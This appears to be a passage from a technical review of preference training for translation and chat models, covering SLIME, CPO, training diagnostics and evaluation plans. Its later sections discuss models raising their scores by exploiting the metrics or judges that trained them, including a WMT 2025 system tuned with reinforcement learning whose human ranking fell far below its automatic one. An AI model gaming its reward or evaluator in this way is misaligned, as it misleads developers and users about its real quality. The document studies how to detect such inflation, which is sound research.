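Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, protect the individual tokens of the rejected output. Most of these tokens are ordinary, correct language, and driving their probabilities towards zero could damage the model's fluency. The SLIME loss has three parts. One is an SFT term on the chosen output. Another widens the gap between the two outputs and switches off once their average log-probabilities per token differ by 1.5. The third is a penalty on every token $t$ in the rejected output that has become too unlikely:

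$$\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-\log\pi_\theta(t)-\delta}\big)\Big]^{p},\qquad \delta=1.25,\quad p=2.5.$$

| Probability of the rejected token | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.29 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 76 |

The loss averages this penalty over the tokens and multiplies it by 0.1. The penalty applies to mistaken and correct tokens alike. In the Bonn pair it would protect "because" and "strike", but it would also penalize pushing the probability of "tomorrow" towards zero.

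SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of 10, for all three models that Afanasyev and Iov trained. On the harder Arena-Hard questions it was slightly ahead for two models and behind for Llama3.2-3B, by 9.7 to 11.1. The results for Gemma3-4B show where the benefit came from:

| Training of Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.15 | 11.8 |
| SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
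| SLIME without the SFT term | 5.21 | 11.1 |
| SLIME without the token penalty | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| SLIME with $p=3$ | 5.66 | 12.7 |

Removing SLIME's SFT term lowered its MT-Bench score more than twice as much as removing its token penalty. The penalty's benefit also depends on its exponent. With $p=3$, the score was lower than with no penalty, and no exponent other than 2.5 scored above 5.86. Differences of this size may be mostly noise. All three models also had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so although SLIME is an interesting idea, there is little evidence for its most original part.

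### What the remedies need and cost

| Remedy | What it needs | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT term | Chosen outputs worth imitating | Almost none | Also holds the model to poor chosen outputs |
| DPO-Positive | The frozen model and one more setting | Almost none | The same |
| CHES filter | A pass through the data with the model | 50 minutes for 60,000 pairs | May discard most of the data |
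| Reward calibration | Gradient sizes at the output layer | 4% to 18% more training time | Little effect on healthy runs |
| Adaptive penalty | One more setting | Almost none | Spares errors the model finds likely |
| Score in the prompt | A score for both outputs | Twice as many pairs | Every later prompt must request a score |
| SLIME | Seven settings | Small, with no frozen model | Hard to tune |

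Pang and colleagues measured the CHES filter's running time on eight H100 processors. Training on the full dataset took about 40 minutes, so the filter more than doubled the total time.

Pang and colleagues also tested several remedies on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, and none of these beat plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
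| DPO with an SFT term | 4.25 | 8.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53 | 4.04 |
| DPO after removing the 10% of pairs with the highest CHES scores | 8.13 | 13.91 |
| DPO after removing 50% | 6.16 | 11.93 |

They took the plain DPO model from another team and trained the others themselves, so differences in tuning may explain part of the result. The data probably matters more. SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses had almost ruined this model, and both the SFT term and DPO-Positive keep the model close to those same responses. If the chosen outputs are mediocre, letting them become less likely may improve the model.

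The right remedy therefore depends on the chosen side. In translation, where a scorer has picked strong outputs for that side, an SFT term adds little overhead and prevents the worst failures. The adaptive penalty is worth trying next, since it takes only a few lines of code. For chat data with uneven chosen answers, there is better evidence for putting the score in the prompt. For refusals and other tasks where nearby answers can be harmful, developers should first remove pairs whose two sides are of the same type.

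### Signs to watch during training

The training loss keeps improving during displacement, so a developer has to watch other measurements, all of which require a few hundred prompts held out from training.

| Sign | What to measure | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Falling chosen outputs | Average log-probability per token on both sides of the pairs | The chosen side drops below its starting value and keeps falling |
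| Falling alternatives | The same figure for good middle-scored outputs | They fall along with both sides |
| Repetition | Share of four-word sequences that occur more than once in an output | The share rises above the starting model's |
| Style drift | Length, and BLEU or chrF against fixed references | Outputs move steadily away from the references |

The log-probabilities need checking throughout the run. In *ACPO*'s experiments, DPO's implicit reward for chosen responses rose at first and declined markedly only after step 1,000, so a short trial run would not have shown the decline.

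A fall in the probability of the chosen outputs is a warning sign but doesn't prove harm, because the probability may have moved to equally good outputs. The middle-scored outputs that best-against-worst pairing discards can help check this, since the scorer has already rated them and the model has not trained on them. If their probability holds steady or rises while that of the chosen outputs falls, the displacement is probably benign.

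*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a pattern called squeezing, in which both sides of the pair lose probability to outputs the model was already confident about. A developer can detect this by also tracking the log-probability of the starting model's ordinary output for each prompt. If it rises sharply while everything else falls, that suggests the model is losing variety.

Repetition is easy to measure and usually indicates more advanced damage. Yang and colleagues saw it in translation when $\beta$ was low. Because repeated phrases are easy to predict, repetition can also raise the average log-probability of generated text, so a high average alone doesn't show that the model is undamaged.

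Style drift is the hardest sign to interpret, because the new wording may be just as accurate. A developer should read the 50 or so outputs that have changed most since training began and count the new errors. The drift is harmless if there are almost none. If there are many, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and train again with an SFT term or a weaker push on the rejected side.

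## Checking that the model improved and not only its score

A developer who picks preference pairs with a scorer often grades the trained model with the same scorer. A higher grade can then mean the model writes better outputs, or only that it writes more of whatever the scorer rewards.

### Why a second scorer may not settle the question

Suppose the random error in the earlier simple model is instead a bias, where the scorer gives points for traits that don't make the output better, such as a certain phrasing. Unlike random error, a bias follows a pattern in the text that a model can learn. The bias still accounts for half of the average score gap between chosen and rejected outputs, so if a model learns quality and bias equally well, half of its score gain comes from bias.

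Grading with another scorer reveals this only if that scorer has different biases. Let $G$ be the model's gain on the scorer that picked the pairs, and $c$ the correlation between the two scorers' biases. If both biases vary equally, the expected gain on the second scorer is

$$\frac{G}{2}+c\,\frac{G}{2}=\frac{1+c}{2}\,G.$$

When $c=0$, the second scorer shows only the real half of the gain. When $c=0.8$, it shows 90% of the gain, so almost all of the improvement looks real.

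### The checks on the CPO model

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to choose the preference pairs for CPO and to evaluate the trained model. To check whether this biased the results, they rebuilt the dataset with each scorer alone and trained ALMA-13B again on each version. The table shows how much higher each new model scored than the original.

| Scorer that picked the pairs | Out of English: KIWI-XXL | Out of English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
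|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL | +3.21 | +1.21 | +1.09 | +2.08 |
| XCOMET | +2.77 | +1.33 | +0.83 | +2.43 |

In every column, the scorer gave the higher grade to the model trained on its own pairs. But the other model's gain was 76% to 91% as large, and Xu and colleagues conclude that there was no significant bias.

The test rules out a large bias peculiar to one scorer, but not a bias that both share, and both come from the COMET family. In the simple model above, a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between their biases would produce the same percentages even if half of the gain were bias. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two scorers may be related and report that the model also improved on BLEURT, a neural metric outside that family.

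Their human evaluation is stronger evidence. They split 400 Chinese sentences from the test set evenly among four bilingual speakers, who rated two English translations of each sentence on a scale from 0 to 6. One translation came from ALMA-13B and the other from the CPO-trained model, and the speakers didn't know which was which. The average rating was 4.86 for ALMA-13B and 5.16 for the CPO-trained model.

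The two translations tied on 40% of the sentences. The published win rates count a tie as a win for both models. When ties are counted separately, the CPO-trained model won 37.5% of the comparisons and lost 22.2%. People therefore preferred its translations in this direction, by about 150 wins to 89, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

Chinese to English was also a favourable direction to pick. CPO raised its KIWI-XXL score by 2.76 points, compared with less than 0.8 for each of the other four languages into English. The raters saw no translations out of English, where the average KIWI-XXL gain was largest but BLEU fell. They also saw no translations from the model trained with SFT on the chosen outputs, which had achieved 59% of CPO's KIWI-XXL gain on Chinese to English. Their ratings therefore show that training on this dataset helped, but they don't show whether the rejected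 outputs contributed.

### An argument from failed runs

Xu and colleagues also argue that a model can't easily raise its score by exploiting the scorer. They trained models with DPO and SFT on the same metric-picked data, and some scores fell. They reason that if those methods couldn't benefit from metric bias, CPO's gains can't come from bias alone.

However, SFT did raise the average score for translation into English, on both scorers and on a third, smaller one from the same family. Plain DPO failed, but apparently because it learned little of use from these pairs, so it would have picked up little of their quality or their bias.

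The same reasoning would also rule out real improvement, because if DPO and SFT couldn't raise their scores by translating better, then CPO couldn't have either. The human ratings contradict that conclusion for Chinese to English, so the reasoning is unsound. The failed runs are best left out of the case for CPO.

### Metric interference

Xu, Murray and colleagues were more cautious with X-ALMA, building its preference pairs without a scorer because they would evaluate it with metrics such as XCOMET. They always rejected the model's own translation. This avoids the scorer's bias, but they admit it may mislabel some pairs.

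*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) named the general problem metric interference. It occurs when a metric influences a system's outputs and the same metric, or a related one, then grades them. The paper studied a direct form, in which a metric picks the final output from several candidates, and an indirect form, in which it selects training data.

The direct form sampled 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and kept the one most similar to the others according to one metric. In the table, greedy decoding means always taking the most probable next token.

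| How the model's output is selected | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET-XL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 |
| By COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 |
| By BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 |

Each metric's score was highest for the outputs selected with that metric. XCOMET-XL, which was not used for selection, improved in both cases, while chrF fell by 3 to 4 points. COMET and BLEURT disagreed here, but all the neural metrics agreed in the other three translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested.

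COMET and BLEURT scores had a correlation of 0.75 across individual translations. Selecting by BLEURT also distorted COMET's scores, though less than selecting by COMET did. BLEURT is therefore not independent of COMET, which weakens the BLEURT check on the CPO model.

The indirect form is closer to preference training. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 translations selected from 10 million, either at random or by one of three metrics. On each metric, the model trained on that metric's selection again scored highest. But models trained on selected data beat the one trained on random data on most metrics, including those that count shared words or characters. The gains were real, and interference mainly made it hard to tell which selection metric was best.

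They did not test preference training itself, but they expect indirect interference to be weaker than direct interference. If they are right, CPO's gains are inflated but partly real.

Interference also affects the estimates Xu and colleagues used to convert score differences into agreement with human judges. Those estimates assume that neither system was trained on the metric or used it to select outputs. For a model trained on pairs chosen with the metric, a gain of 1.24 points on KIWI-XXL probably justifies less than 80% confidence that human judges would agree.

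### What human raters found at WMT 2025

The WMT competition is a larger test because its organisers rank systems automatically and then have people evaluate most of the best ones. In 2025, the automatic ranking for most languages combined three neural metrics with two language-model judges. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (August 2025) that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs.

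The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking for all but one of the evaluated language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) then reported the human results. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and gave it a score from 0 to 100. The table shows six of the pairs for which the automatic ranking had put the system first.

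| From English into | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Its human score | Best machine translation's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The ranks include a professional human translation. For Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, which probably explains the score of 3.2. Metrics that receive no label for the target language would tend to miss this mistake.

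Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two rankings may come from how the system was trained. Its developers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes outputs more likely when they score above their group's average. The reward came from XCOMET-XXL and a language model given a judging prompt called GEMBA. The automatic ranking used a smaller XCOMET and the GEMBA prompt with two other language models. The scorers used for training and ranking were different but closely related, and combining five scorers did not prevent the inflated ranking.

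This evidence comes from reinforcement learning, not from training on preference pairs, and GRPO probably optimizes harder against the scorer because it keeps scoring new outputs as the model changes. The system tuned to metrics was still the best entry in 10 language pairs among the smaller, more restricted systems, which compete in their own category.

People have also confirmed gains from metric-driven training. *Mending the Holes* (2026) describes reinforcement learning designed to stop a translation model from exploiting its reward. In blind comparisons of translations from Azerbaijani into Portuguese, people preferred the trained model's version 42% of the time and an existing model's 24% of the time, and rated the other 34% as ties. From English into Kannada, the trained model won 51% of comparisons and lost 10%, with 39% ties.

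### Newer evidence on the scorers themselves

Even without interference, the metrics that worked for ALMA may be too weak for today's translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested several scorers on the WMT 2025 human ratings. For each source passage, the team took eight translations from different systems and used Kendall's tau to measure how well each scorer reproduced the human ranking. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

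| Scorer | English to Chinese | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| MetricX-24, XL version | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, comparing pairs | 16.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 22.4% | 30.6% |

With ties excluded, KIWI-XXL ranked only about 53% of the Chinese pairs and 54% of the Russian pairs correctly. Wu and colleagues call this a complete failure of traditional metrics.

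Noisy human ratings explain part of the failure. In the WMT 2025 data, two annotators' scores for the same passages had an average correlation of only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian, so no scorer could have matched them closely. But the language-model judges were compared against the same ratings and did three to four times as well. The passages were also whole paragraphs from strong systems, a harder test than the sentences in the 2024 experiment. KIWI-XXL may still separate good translations from poor ones, but anyone building pairs from several strong systems in 2026 should expect many label errors from it.

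WMT planned to go further in 2026 and have people evaluate every submitted system except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to decide which ones to drop.

### Win rates for chat models

Chat developers face the same problem when one language-model judge picks the pairs and another computes the win rate. Pombal and colleagues found that judges are also subject to interference. When Prometheus 2, an open judge model, selected Chinese-to-English translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

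The best-known correction is for length. AlpacaEval 2 fits a logistic model to the judge's verdicts and removes the part that length explains. In simplified form, the model is

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(a+b\,\ell),$$

where $\ell$ measures how much longer the answer is than the baseline's, $b$ is the effect of length on the verdict and $a$ is everything else. The length-controlled win rate sets $\ell$ to zero. If $a=0$, $b=1$ and $\ell=0.85$, the raw win rate is 70% but the length-controlled rate is 50%, so the whole advantage came from length.

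This correction removes only one bias, so others may remain, such as a preference for headings or a certain tone. It can also discount real quality, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information. A developer should report both rates and look closely at any method that improves only one.

Controlling for length doesn't remove the bias that can arise when the test judge is related to the model that labelled the training data. GPT-4 supplied the original ratings in UltraFeedback, and AlpacaEval 2 normally uses GPT-4 Turbo, so a model trained on those ratings is tested by a judge closely related to its labeller. Li, Sun and colleagues' leakage experiments showed that labels alone can pass on some of a judge's preferences. Using a third judge from another company is a better check than using a second benchmark with the same judge.

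Qian's essay experiment is an extreme case because the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled the pairs and graded the trained models. The final model, trained with an SFT term to restore length, won 77% of 24 comparisons, counting ties as half, and 69% of the 16 comparisons where the outputs were similar in length. Sixteen comparisons are too few to show that length caused the difference, and Qian notes that no human evaluation has confirmed the judge's preferences.

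An earlier attempt in the same project improved the score without any visible benefit. Qian built a reward from the rhythm of essays read aloud by a speech synthesiser, giving better scores to essays whose rhythm was closer to that of human ones. Selecting essays by this reward reduced their average distance from human essays from 2.28 to 1.71. But in blind comparisons, human raters picked the essay with the better score in only 8 of 16 cases, and the judge did so in 9. This test rules out a large preference for the better-scoring essays, but it is too small to detect a modest one.

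### An evaluation plan

The plan needs three models: the starting model, one trained with SFT on the chosen outputs, and one trained on the full pairs. The two trained models should use the same prompts, the same chosen outputs and equally careful tuning. CPO's loss is the SFT loss plus a preference term, so the difference between the two trained models shows what the rejected outputs add. Plain DPO has no SFT term, so comparing it with the SFT model changes two things at once. A developer who uses DPO should also train a version with an SFT term.

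1. Set aside test prompts that played no part in training or tuning, and write down in advance what result would count as a failure. Qian set an acceptable range for essay length beforehand and rejected the collapsed models without a judged comparison.
2. Grade all three models with the scorer that picked the pairs. This shows whether training worked as intended, but not whether the outputs are better.
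3. Grade them again with an unrelated scorer. A different name is not enough, because many translation metrics learn from the same kinds of human ratings. For translation, a language model that compares outputs in both orders is a good choice if it comes from a different family than the systems that supplied candidates.
4. Measure word overlap with human references, using BLEU or chrF. For chat, measure length, formatting and repetition instead, and add tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.
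5. Have people compare outputs blind, in random order and with ties allowed.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) follows a similar plan for systems that pick among their own outputs. It uses one metric only for selection, evaluates with five others that compare translations with human references, and adds human ratings for English to Japanese.

Word overlap is useful for spotting possible problems but not for measuring quality. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric's comparisons of strong systems matched human ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. chrF scored 0.46, while the neural metrics scored between 0.65 and 0.68. But chrF's errors differ from those of the neural metrics, so it can help identify a change that they all score higher, as with the chrF loss after training on multi-system data.

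| Scorer that picked the pairs | Unrelated scorer | Word overlap | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Steady | Confirm with a human comparison |
| Up | Up | Clearly down | Read the changed outputs, and let the human comparison decide |
| Up | Flat or down | Any | Treat the gain as bias until people say otherwise |
| Flat | Flat | Clearly down | Check for over-rejection |

The human comparison has to be large enough to detect a preference. The next table uses a standard approximation to give the sample size needed for an 80% chance of doing so at the usual 5% significance level.

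| True share of wins, leaving out ties | Pairs needed, leaving out ties | Sentences needed if 40% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85 | 142 |
| 60% | 194 | 323 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,305 |

So Qian's figure of 300 pairs to detect a 60% preference is about right for data with many ties, but more than needed for data without any. In Xu and colleagues' evaluation, the CPO-trained model won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, so 400 sentences were enough. The difference between the SFT model and the model trained on full pairs will usually be smaller, so detecting it will usually take a larger sample.

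If the budget covers only one human comparison, it should be between the preference-trained model and a model trained with SFT on the chosen outputs, since SFT is the simpler alternative. The sample should include several languages or types of prompt, especially those where the automatic measures disagree.
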